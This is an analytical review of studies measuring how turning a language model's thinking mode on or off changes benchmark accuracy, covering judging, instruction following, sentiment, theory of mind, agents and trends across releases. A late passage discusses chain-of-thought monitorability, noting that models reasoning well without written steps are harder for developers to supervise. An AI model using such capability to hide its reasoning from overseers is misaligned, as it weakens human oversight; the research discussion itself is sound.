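| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Thinking corrected almost ten verdicts for each one it made wrong on reasoning items, but only slightly more than one on ordinary chat. The study does not name the model behind these figures, but three of the four rows closely match its Qwen3-4B scores. The exception is the reasoning row, where the accuracy gap between thinking on and off is 14.9 points, compared with 19.0 in the main Qwen3-4B results.

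Thinking also made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to the order of the answers. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 76.4% of reasoning items with thinking off and 96.4% with thinking on. The pattern across categories held in a test covering 23 languages, where thinking raised the reasoning score from 73.3 to 93.6 and left the ordinary chat score at about 94.

Thinking improved safety judgements less. Qwen3-1.7B scored 71.6 with thinking off and 71.7 with it on. Adding a written list of criteria to the prompt raised the thinking-off score to 84.5. The model seems to have lacked a clear standard for a good refusal, one that it could not work out by reasoning more.

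### Instructions that gain and instructions that lose

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on the 541 prompts of IFEval with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10 to 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

The average loss is weak evidence that thinking does harm. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop. With thinking on, it passed about 45 prompts that it had failed with thinking off, and failed about 64 that it had passed. That is a difference of 3.5 points, with a paired standard error of about 1.9 points. The Qwen team found small gains on the same benchmark, possibly because it sampled its answers while Senthil Kumar had the model always take the most probable token. Four hybrid models from Tencent's Hunyuan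 line, run in the same way as Senthil Kumar's Qwen3 models, were level or up to 3.3 points better with thinking on.

The prompts that changed follow a pattern. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of instruction into three groups:

| Group | What the instructions need | Qwen3, all sizes | Hunyuan, range of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 5 types | Counting, or coordinating parts of the whole answer | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
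| Precision, 9 types | An exact local form, which one stray character can break | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral, 11 types | Various | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The Qwen3 column proves little by itself, because Senthil Kumar formed the groups partly by looking at which types gained and lost in those models. The Hunyuan column does test the grouping, because the groups were already fixed. All four models gained on planning and lost on precision. This pattern is also better evidence than the number of changed prompts, because some prompts would change between any two differently produced answers.

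Part of the precision loss comes from longer final answers, which have more chances for error. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. But that comparison includes at most 58% of the pairs and leaves out those where thinking changed the length most, so 2 points is only a rough estimate of the effect at equal length.

The average can therefore stay the same even when thinking has two real effects that cancel out. Turning thinking on may improve answers that need a planned structure and worsen those that need an exact format.

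### Sentiment, emotion and survey answers

Turning thinking on or off makes little difference when a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared the two modes on this task and two others, sorting product reviews into five classes and short posts into 27 emotions. It measured F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds. The table gives the F1 gaps between modes for Qwen3 with no worked examples in the prompt.

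| Model | Film reviews, 2 labels | Product reviews, 5 labels | Emotions, 27 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | −6.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | −0.7 | 6.9 |

Every score on film reviews was above 96, which left little room for thinking to improve accuracy. Thinking had no consistent effect on product reviews. All four models classified emotions more accurately with thinking on, even when each mode had its best number of worked examples. Huang and Wang suggest that telling similar emotions apart, such as disappointment and sadness, requires weighing small cues, while a model that deliberates over a plainly positive review can give minor complaints too much weight.

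These gaps are modest, even though the thinking-off condition was close to answer-only. The prompt asked for the label and then a brief explanation, so with thinking off the models chose a label before writing any reasoning. Even on the 27-label task, thinking added at most 7 points for Qwen3. Magistral-24B gained 16.0 points, but its thinking-off score was unusually low, and worked examples reduced the gap to 8.8.

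The study's most striking figure, a loss of 19.9 points on film reviews, comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which have separate weights, not from turning thinking on and off in one model. With worked examples, both scored 99.3, so R1 was evidently able to do the task.

Thinking also makes little difference to how accurately models predict a particular person's survey answers. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) gave three models the past answers of 500 people in a German household survey and had the models predict those people's answers to 183 other questions. Average accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between thinking on and off.

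Of those comparisons, only the one for Gemma 4 uses a single set of weights. The researchers tested that model with and without a prompt to think first, but used separate thinking and direct-answer models for Qwen3 and Ministral 3. Averaged over ten ways of presenting the person's history, Gemma 4 scored 71.8% without thinking and 71.6% with it. For individual presentations, thinking raised the score by up to 2.6 points and lowered it by up to 3.4.

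Accuracy may miss differences between people here, because a model can score well by predicting the most common answer for everyone. Qwen3 scored about 65% without any information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann also measured how well the predictions ranked people on each question, for example from least to most satisfied. On that measure, thinking raised Gemma 4's average correlation with the real answers by 0.036. Thinking may therefore help models tell people apart slightly better, even though it does not bring the average prediction closer to the truth.

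### Operations on characters

*SyntaxBench* found lower accuracy with thinking enabled on character-level tasks, but its full results show that thinking can help or hurt depending on the prompt. With no worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 91.9% of the time with thinking off and 95.5% with it on. With four examples, it scored 95.2% with thinking off and 88.6% with it on.

The loss with four examples is too large and too one-sided to be due to chance. Almost all of it came from the model rejecting real palindromes. It recognised 90.8% of them with thinking off and 77.3% with thinking on. The examples in the prompt show a bare answer after each question, which may have led the model to answer too quickly with thinking on. *SyntaxBench* does not test this, but comparing the length of the thinking with and without examples would.

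Scores on the other character tasks barely changed. Gemma 4 31B scored nearly the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, where it was already above 90% with four examples.

### Misleading statements in the prompt

The benefit of thinking depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed short statements before each of 6,828 school science and language questions. Some were helpful, some were irrelevant, and some contradicted the lesson the question was based on. For example, one question asks which figure of speech appears in a joke, and a misleading statement defines a paradox as exaggeration for emphasis.

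| Statements before the question | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 → 96.2 (9.9) | 70.1 → 83.1 (13.0) |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2 → 94.9 (8.7) | 73.0 → 82.5 (9.5) |
| One misleading | 76.2 → 79.9 (3.7) | 69.7 → 71.2 (1.5) |
| Two misleading | 74.9 → 77.0 (2.2) | 63.6 → 62.5 (−1.1) |
| One helpful and one misleading | 85.8 → 93.0 (7.3) | 74.4 → 83.3 (8.9) |

Adding two misleading statements lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points with thinking off and 19.2 with it on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies misinformation. That fits the larger drop, but Qwen3-8B still scored slightly higher with thinking on than off. Hunyuan scored 1.1 points lower with thinking on, but that difference is about 1.3 unpaired standard errors and could be chance.

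A ceiling effect cannot explain why the benefit of thinking shrinks, because Qwen3-8B's gap between thinking on and off, measured in log-odds, fell from 1.39 with no statements to 0.12 with two misleading ones. The model may apply the false definition more carefully with thinking on, and so reach the wrong answer, but rely more on what it learned in training with thinking off.

Adding one correct statement to a prompt that contained a misleading one restored most of the benefit of thinking. Thinking seems to help a model much more in choosing between two conflicting statements than in rejecting a false one that nothing in the prompt contradicts. In services that put search results into the prompt, a single bad source could remove most of the advantage of thinking.

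### Theory of mind

Theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model can work out what a character in a story believes, including what one character thinks another believes. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that reasoning models have no consistent advantage over non-reasoning models on these tests. Much of their evidence compares separate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, or OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4o. Only the two Qwen3 pairs compare the same model with thinking on and off.

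| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM, nested beliefs up to four levels deep | 55.8 → 48.1 (−7.7) | 58.6 → 68.0 (9.4) |
| ToMATO, conversations | 70.5 → 64.8 (−5.7) | 73.2 → 71.4 (−1.8) |
| ToMBench, many kinds of mental state | 67.4 → 72.9 (5.5) | 75.4 → 77.5 (2.1) |

Cut-off answers may account for some of the losses. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and thinking about a hard question can easily use that many. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and had it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6, well above its ordinary score with thinking either on or off. They read this as evidence that long thinking harms social reasoning, but the score would also be expected to rise if the ordinary thinking-on runs often ended without an answer.

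The same doubt applies to the finding that R1's errors on HiToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. At four to five characters per token, a 2,048-token limit would cut responses off at about that length. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit would show whether the errors come from the reasoning or from responses being cut off before they give an answer.

One result suggests that writing out steps does help with nested beliefs. With thinking off, an instruction to reason step by step raised Qwen3-32B's HiToM score from 52.5 to 64.7. The starting score is lower than the 58.6 in the main comparison, so the runs evidently differed, but the gain is larger than that discrepancy.

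### Small gaps with different causes

A small gap can mean that the model scores near full marks in both modes, that it fails in both, or that thinking really makes no difference. The table includes all three cases. The character tasks used four worked examples.

| Task and model | Off | On | Likely reason for the small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Qwen3-32B | 98.2 | 98.6 | Ceiling |
| Finding a letter in a string, Gemma 4 31B | 99.3 | 99.2 | Ceiling |
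| Copying text between two character positions, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | Floor: too hard in both modes |
| Counting the edits between two strings, Qwen3.6-27B | 32.8 | 29.8 | No benefit, with plenty of room |
| Safety judgements, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | No benefit, with plenty of room |
| IFEval, Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | Gains and losses cancel |

Only the two rows with plenty of room for improvement and no sign of cancelling effects are good evidence that a task is insensitive to thinking, and even they apply to one model each. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs more than the two averages: how much room for improvement was left, how many wrong answers thinking corrected, and how many right answers it made wrong. If thinking corrected 100 answers and made another 100 wrong, the task is sensitive to thinking even though the accuracy gap is zero.

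MMLU-Pro also seems to have low sensitivity to thinking, since V3.1 gained little there despite having room to improve. But DeepSeek published only averages, so readers cannot tell whether thinking changed few answers or changed many in both directions.

### The number of dependent steps

Some problems probably lose the most accuracy with thinking off because they need a long series of steps, each using the result of the one before, and so gain most from written working.

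Scores without any written working fit this explanation. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) had models answer without reasoning first. Qwen3.5-27B was least accurate on the problems that usually need the longest solutions. It scored 8.4% and 10.6% on two sets of HMMT problems, 20.3% on AMC 12 (an easier school contest), and 46.7% on the GSM8K word problems.

The GSM8K result also shows why the usual gap between modes can fail to reveal this dependence. In tests by Nie and colleagues, the same model scored 95.5% with thinking off when it could write working in its answer. Thinking gave no visible further benefit, even in replies that finished. Written steps therefore add almost 50 points on GSM8K, though the exact difference is uncertain because the two scores come from different testers. A short visible solution is enough to get this gain. Contest problems have a large gap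 between modes because their solutions are too long, or too hard to find, for the visible working that models usually write with thinking off.

The steps also have to come before the answer. When Sin and colleagues told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, Qwen3.5-27B's scores on the mathematics tests rose by 0 to 3.6 points. The instruction may improve the first answer slightly, but the model cannot use a justification it has not yet written.

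Edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, is an exception because neither model showed a clear gain from thinking. Qwen3.6-27B scored 3 points lower with thinking on, and Gemma 4 31B scored 2 points higher. With 400 questions, the unpaired standard error of either gap is about 3.3 points. Written steps should help a great deal on this task, because the standard method fills in a grid where each cell depends on its neighbours.

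Written reasoning can handle the task, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which always thinks, scored 89.0% on it in *SyntaxBench*. Room for many steps evidently helps only if the model reliably carries out a method that works.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, separated planning the steps from carrying them out. They tested Qwen3-32B on 2,417 questions that each require two to four linked facts, such as a film's director and that director's birthplace. Scores run from 0 to 1.

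| What the model had to do | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of the given steps depends on which | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Answer each given step from the documents | 0.419 | 0.579 |
| Devise the steps and link them correctly | 0.705 | 0.745 |

The first row shows a ceiling effect. The other two had room to improve, and thinking helped much more with answering the steps than with devising them. Part of the gain in answers may come from their wording, because the score counts words shared with a reference answer. With thinking off, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.504 on answering the steps, higher than the 32B model, which suggests that the larger model's answers were wrong in form as well as content.

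### The chance to check and backtrack

Thinking also lets a model detect a mistake and try another approach before it answers. This should help most where mistakes are easy to spot, as in mathematics, where a model can substitute its solution back into the equation, and programming, where it can trace its code on an example. Qwen3-8B used words that signal reconsideration 20 to 28 times as often per token with thinking on, which fits this explanation. The judging results fit too, because a judge that checks both answers should give the same verdict whichever comes first.

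Instructions about exact form lost the most, even though a rule such as "use no commas" is very easy to check. This is probably because the model finishes thinking before it writes the final text, so thinking cannot correct that text. Senthil Kumar also measured how closely the thinking text matched each instruction. For planning instructions, the match hardly predicted success, with a correlation of about 0.02. The match was closest, on average, in cases that passed with thinking off and failed with it on, so the models had apparently considered the rule and then broken it.

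Checking also fails when the model has nothing reliable to check against. In the cube-counting tests, Qwen3.5 models often misread the image early and carried the mistake through the rest of their reasoning. Similarly, with the misleading science statements, rereading a false definition does not reveal that it is false, but a correct statement beside it gives the model something to compare.

### Facts that are recalled or not

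Thinking probably adds little on factual questions, because answering them depends on whether the fact is in the model's weights. The small gaps on MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro fit this.

With thinking on, V4-Pro gained 12.9 points on the short factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified. The smaller V4-Flash rose from 23.1 to 34.1, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, which copies DeepSeek's results. The two gains are almost the same in log-odds, at 0.52 and 0.54, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

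Recall may therefore be less all-or-nothing than it seems, if thinking lets a model compare several candidate answers. Alternatively, the models may guess more often at Max instead of declining to answer. The scores count only right answers, so they cannot distinguish better recall from more guessing, but the share of wrong answers in each mode would distinguish them.

For factual questions, web search probably helps more than extra thinking. DeepSeek reports that V3.1, with thinking on and web search, answered 93.4% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. In the V4 comparison, V4-Pro scored 57.9 at Max. The models and question sets differ, but the gap is very large.

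Results are mixed for finding a fact in a long document, which should also need little reasoning because the answer is already in the text. Thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's scores on RULER, but V4-Pro lost 38.8 points on MRCR with thinking off, slightly more than on competitive programming. In log-odds, the MRCR loss was 1.83, larger than the loss on GPQA Diamond.

MRCR makes the model pick out one of several similar passages. This is closer to a problem with dependent steps, which may explain much of the loss. A long-document task can therefore rank near the top or the bottom, depending on what the model has to do with the text.

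### Agents that reason between turns

Software agents can reason between commands and learn from the results, which would explain why the gap between thinking on and off is small for their work but large for programming contests. The terminal results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fit this explanation well, since both models did slightly better with thinking off.

V4-Pro gained 7 to 9 points from thinking on similar work, still far less than the 36.7 points it gained on LiveCodeBench. The explanation may therefore also apply to V4-Pro, but only partly.

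Customer-service work is harder to explain. Opus 4.7 gained 14.6 points from thinking on τ²-Bench Telecom, where it also acts over many turns with tools. Thinking may help more there because mistakes are harder to reverse. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit and rerun the tests, while an agent that wrongly changes a customer's account may already have failed the task. The bomb-defusal game, which ends at the first wrong action, fits this explanation. Uncapped thinking raised its agents' success rate by 39 points, even though they already wrote private notes before every move.

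If this is right, the gap should depend more on whether the agent can recover from mistakes than on the number of turns. A tester could check by running the same tasks in both modes, with and without an undo command. The gap should be smaller with the undo command.

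## Is the gap narrowing across releases?

The gap narrows between releases only if the thinking-off score rises more than the thinking-on score, so a new model can do much better than its predecessor with thinking off and still have a wider gap. Thinking-off scores have risen in the Claude and Qwen lines and stayed flat in DeepSeek's. The gap has clearly narrowed only in the Qwen line, where the newer model also writes far more working in its answers.

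### Why a gap can widen and then shrink

Suppose a developer tests five releases on one benchmark, and for each one, turning thinking on multiplies the odds of a right answer by 7.4, a log-odds difference of 2.

| Invented release | Off | On | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 56.6 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 73.2 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 96.7 | 16.7 |

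Both scores rise with every release. The gap between them doubles by the third release and then shrinks by almost two thirds, although thinking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor throughout. In the early releases, the thinking-on score is passing through the middle of the scale, where a given change in the odds adds the most points. In later releases, it is near the maximum and can rise only a little, so the gap narrows as the thinking-off score continues to rise.

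If the log-odds difference stays at d, the gap is widest when the two scores lie equally far on either side of 50. As a fraction of full marks, it is then

widest gap = (e^(d/2) − 1) / (e^(d/2) + 1)

If the log-odds of a correct answer differ by 2 between the two modes, the gap in accuracy can be at most 46 points. Qwen3-8B scored 26.9 on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 75.6 with it on, which is close to the widest gap possible for its log-odds difference. A successor that improved by the same log-odds in both modes would have a smaller gap on that test, even though it depended on thinking just as much.

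### The direction in three model lines

The table gives the closest match to a like-for-like comparison in each line. The scores for Qwen3.5-9B come from *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated six models on the same five tests.

| Line, test and releases | Off | On | Gap in points | Log-odds difference | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPQA Diamond: Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 | 74.9 → 88.5 | 79.6 → 91.4 | 4.7 → 2.9 | 0.27 → 0.32 | Tester and effort setting |
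| Claude, Intelligence Index 4.1.1: Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 37 → 43 | 48 → 55 | 11 → 12 | – | Nothing known |
| Claude: Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | Mode removed | – | – | – | Missing mode |
| Qwen, AIME 2025: Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 → 53.3 | 67.3 → 70.0 | 46.4 → 16.7 | 2.05 → 0.72 | Tester, sampling and size |
| Qwen, GPQA Diamond: Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 → 53.0 | 62.0 → 54.5 | 22.7 → 1.5 | 0.92 → 0.06 | Tester, sampling and size |
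| Qwen, GPQA Diamond: 235B, April to July 2025 | 62.9 → 77.5 | 71.1 → 81.1 | 8.2 → none | – | Separate weights for each mode |
| DeepSeek, GPQA Diamond: V3.1 to V4-Pro | 74.9 → 72.9 | 80.1 → 90.1 | 5.2 → 17.2 | 0.30 → 1.22 | Effort setting |
| DeepSeek, MMLU-Pro: V3.1 to V4-Pro | 83.7 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 87.5 | 1.1 → 4.6 | 0.08 → 0.37 | Effort setting |
| DeepSeek, HMMT: V3.1 to V4-Pro | 33.5 → 31.7 | 84.2 → 95.2 | 50.7 → 63.5 | 2.36 → 3.75 | Questions and effort setting |

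Claude's thinking-off scores rose almost as much as its thinking-on scores on the index, and slightly more than them on GPQA, where both modes are approaching the maximum score. In the Sonnet row, the cleanest comparison in the table, the gap changed by no more than rounding could produce. DeepSeek's gap widened because only its thinking-on scores improved.

In the Qwen rows, the gap on the same 30 AIME questions fell by about 30 points, because the thinking-off score rose by 32 and the thinking-on score by less than 3. Ning and colleagues ran each question once per mode, so their gap has an unpaired standard error of about 12 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fall this large.

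Longer answers with thinking off probably explain much of the narrowing. Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 12,800 tokens per AIME question with thinking off, more than half of the 23,100 it used with thinking on. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens with thinking off on the previous year's AIME. On GPQA, the average with thinking off rose from 1,365 tokens for Qwen3-8B to about 3,100 for Qwen3.5-9B. The AIME years and the testers differ, but one would expect an increase this large if reasoning had moved from the thinking block into the answer.

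The GPQA row also shows a newer and slightly larger model scoring 7.5 points below Qwen3-8B with thinking on, which is hard to believe as a measure of the model's ability. The other *HRBench* results suggest that the test conditions limited the thinking mode's performance.

### Six models in one setup

Ning and colleagues compared methods that let a model decide when to think. As baselines, they tested models from five developers with thinking always on and always off. The averages below cover MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, 167 LiveCodeBench problems and 366 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

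| Model | Year | Off | On | Gap | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 11.9 | 800 | 19,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 2025 | 27.0 | 51.5 | 24.5 | 915 | 13,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 3.7 | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 72.3 | 73.9 | 1.6 | 2,400 | 8,900 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 42.4 | 40.9 | −1.5 | 5,500 | 16,400 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2026 | 18.7 | 11.8 | −6.9 | 14,000 | 26,600 |

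It is unclear from these models whether the gap is narrowing across releases, because no two of them are successive releases in one line. The 2025 models have gaps of 4 to 25 points, and none of the 2026 models gains as much as 2 points from thinking, but the models from the two years also come from different developers.

The amount of visible working differs just as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per answer in the condition labelled thinking off, and they have the two largest gaps. The other four models wrote between 1,700 and 14,000. The label is also misleading for gpt-oss-20b, which has low, medium and high effort settings but whose thinking cannot be turned off. Its lower score presumably comes from the low setting.

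The negative gaps for the Qwen3.5 models are weak evidence about the value of thinking. The 9B model's scores on each test show where the loss arose, and a further run with a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens suggests a reason for it.

| Test, Qwen3.5-9B | Off | On | On, with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
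| LiveCodeBench | 35.9 | 21.6 | 43.7 |
| Codeforces | 32.8 | 23.5 | 35.2 |
| Mean of the five | 52.4 | 50.9 | 57.6 |

The budget doubled the LiveCodeBench score with thinking on, so thinking raised the score by 7.8 points instead of lowering it by 14.3. Replies to the programming problems stayed about as long as before, so the budget probably helped by making the model stop thinking and write a program. With the budget, the average gap is 5.2 points instead of −1.5. Greedy decoding may have made the problem worse, since it can cause a model to repeat itself.

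The means in this table are ten points higher than the averages *HRBench* prints for the same scores. The error is the same in both modes, so it does not change the gap. For the other five models, *HRBench* gives only averages, so readers cannot check them against the individual scores.

The 2B model was probably affected more. With thinking on, its replies averaged 26,600 tokens under a limit of 32,768, so more than half of them must have run past 20,000 tokens. Many of those probably never reached an answer.

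DeepSeek-V3.1's result also differs from DeepSeek's own, which showed gaps of 38.6 points on AIME 2025, 18.4 on LiveCodeBench and 5.2 on GPQA Diamond. Even if thinking added nothing on the other two tests, the average gap over all five would be 12.4 points, more than three times the gap in *HRBench*. An average of 3,200 tokens is also very short for thinking on a set that includes AIME, so the model may not always have thought at full length.

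The prompt could affect accuracy more than turning thinking on or off does. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-9B's GPQA score rose from 53.0 to 69.7 when Ning and colleagues told it to reason in brief, structured notes. That is about 15 points above its ordinary thinking-on score. The baselines therefore understate what the model can do in either mode, so the 1.5-point gap between them is weak evidence that thinking has become unnecessary for graduate-level science.

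*HRBench* shows that Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, has strong thinking-off performance and a small gap under these conditions, but it covers only one Kimi release, so it cannot show whether the gap is narrowing. The outside studies that ran Google's Gemma 4 in both modes cannot show this either, because they cover only one Gemma generation.

### Epoch AI's two trends

Progress has been much faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch fitted a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that each set a record for their kind between September 2024 and June 2026, and another through 10 non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. On these lines, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year and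 the best non-reasoning models gained 6.

No model appears on both lines, and the periods they cover overlap by less than six months. The models also differ in training data and computing power, so the lines don't show that the gap between thinking on and thinking off grows by 8 points a year.

Epoch's classification also rules out that reading. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, the month Anthropic released the first hybrid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later models' scores with thinking off therefore cannot affect that line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself has a single score, 141.8, which Epoch counts as a reasoning score.

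The rule even counts the July 2025 Instruct version of Qwen3-235B as a reasoning model, although it has no thinking mode. Including it does not distort the trend, because it set no record. The Instruct version scored 139.0 and the Thinking version 144.8, but they have separate weights, so the difference is not a gap between two modes of one model.

Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to May 2026 gives a score of about 143. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, released that month, scored 143.6, which hints that quick answers kept improving at about the same rate, although a single model could land near the line by luck. GPT-5.5, released twelve days earlier, scored 158.7. If Instant is the same model with little or no thinking, the gap is about 15 index points, but Epoch does not say how the two are related.

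GLM, a line of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 141.3 to 152.0 between September 2025 and June 2026, and Google's Gemini Flash models also improved a great deal. But Epoch gives each release on the list a single score, which doesn't show how much the models improved in each mode or whether the gap narrowed.

### Better answers with no written steps

Answer-only tests point to real improvement in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) examines what strengthens this ability in OpenAI's models, because developers supervise models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a model that needs less of it is harder to supervise. The paper finds that answer-only reasoning improves with some changes to a model's architecture and with lower perplexity in the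 base model, which is the model before developers train it to answer questions.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2.

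draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the answer-only ability of the finished models. Newer base models differ from older ones in many ways besides perplexity, so a correlation across releases cannot show that better prediction is the only cause. It does suggest that answer-only ability should improve whenever developers make real progress in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

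OpenAI's progress at that stage has been uneven. Its own perplexity figures, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. Perplexity falls from GPT-5.3 onwards and is much lower by GPT-6.2. A tokenizer change may distort the early figures, and OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

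Taken at face value, these figures suggest that until late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through post-training and longer reasoning, which should have raised thinking-on scores much faster than answer-only ones. Since then, answer-only ability should have been rising too, but OpenAI's perplexity figures cannot show whether it has risen fast enough to narrow any gap.

Architecture has also contributed to the change. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes the use of recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An ordinary model passes information through its layers once for each token. Astra sends some of it back through layers it has already used, so it does more computation before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of this computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

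The effect on answer-only tests seems large. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has no setting that turns thinking off, so the testers must have suppressed it another way, which may have lowered the model's accuracy.

A factor of 8.6 in the odds changes the chance of success by very different amounts on easy and hard problems. If the weaker model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, the stronger one has a 68 per cent chance, but if the weaker model has a 1 per cent chance, the stronger one has only an 8 per cent chance. Astra often solves fairly easy problems without written reasoning but still needs it for harder ones.

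### How both can be true

Answer-only accuracy can rise while the gap between thinking on and off widens, because the published gap does not include the answer-only score. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Invented model | Answer-only | Off | On | Gap, on minus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Newer, with as much gain from visible working | 20 | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Newer, with shorter visible working | 20 | 30 | 85 | 55 |

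Both newer models answer twice as many questions as the older one when none of them writes out steps. Both also have a wider gap between thinking on and off, because thinking-on accuracy rose by 25 points, while thinking-off accuracy rose by 10 points in one model and not at all in the other.

The last row may describe DeepSeek. Its thinking-off scores are flat, but its answer-only ability could still have improved if V4-Pro writes less than V3.1 with thinking off. An answer-only test of both models on the same questions would show whether it improved.

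Whether the gap appears to narrow also depends on the questions. Progress in answer-only reasoning should appear first on problems that need only a few steps. The gap is widest in contest mathematics, where solutions are long and a little more computation per token does not replace thousands of tokens of written reasoning.

Post-training is another reason thinking-on scores could rise faster than thinking-off scores. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the best open models gained 10 points in a year, models with no better perplexity would gain about 5.

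Those 5 points must come from something other than better prediction, such as reinforcement learning or longer thinking. Much of that work goes into the thinking mode, so it probably raises thinking-on scores more. This isn't always so, since Qwen's Instruct-2507 improved a lot without a thinking mode. Ivanov's estimate also covers only open models, and he is unsure how far it applies to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

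### What missing modes and new tests hide

The gap may have narrowed or widened in the strongest models without published scores showing it. Anthropic's strongest current models always think, and DeepSeek has published no thinking-off scores for the final V4-Pro or for V4.1-Flash. The evidence on frontier models in late 2026 is therefore mostly answer-only, while most on/off comparisons come from smaller or older models.

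Switching benchmarks may bias published results towards widening gaps. Developers tend to drop a test once their best scores approach full marks, which is when its gap has to shrink. In the invented series at the start of this section, a developer who dropped the test after the third release would have published the gaps of 23, 42 and 46 points but not the later fall. The replacement would be a harder test with low thinking-off scores, and the gap could start growing again. V4-Pro had low thinking-off scores on HMMT, Apex and Humanity's Last Exam, which left plenty of room for thinking to help.

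Longer thinking-off answers bias the record the other way, towards narrowing, as the Qwen results show.

Current evidence suggests that newer models often score higher than older ones with thinking off, but that the gap between thinking on and off is not generally narrowing. This conclusion relies heavily on two pairs of releases. The gap barely changed between the two Sonnet models, which were tested under the same conditions. It clearly widened between the two DeepSeek models on two stable tests, though that comparison involved a new effort setting. Neither pair includes a model released after June 2026. Testing one more pair on a fixed set of questions, with token counts for both modes, could change the conclusion.
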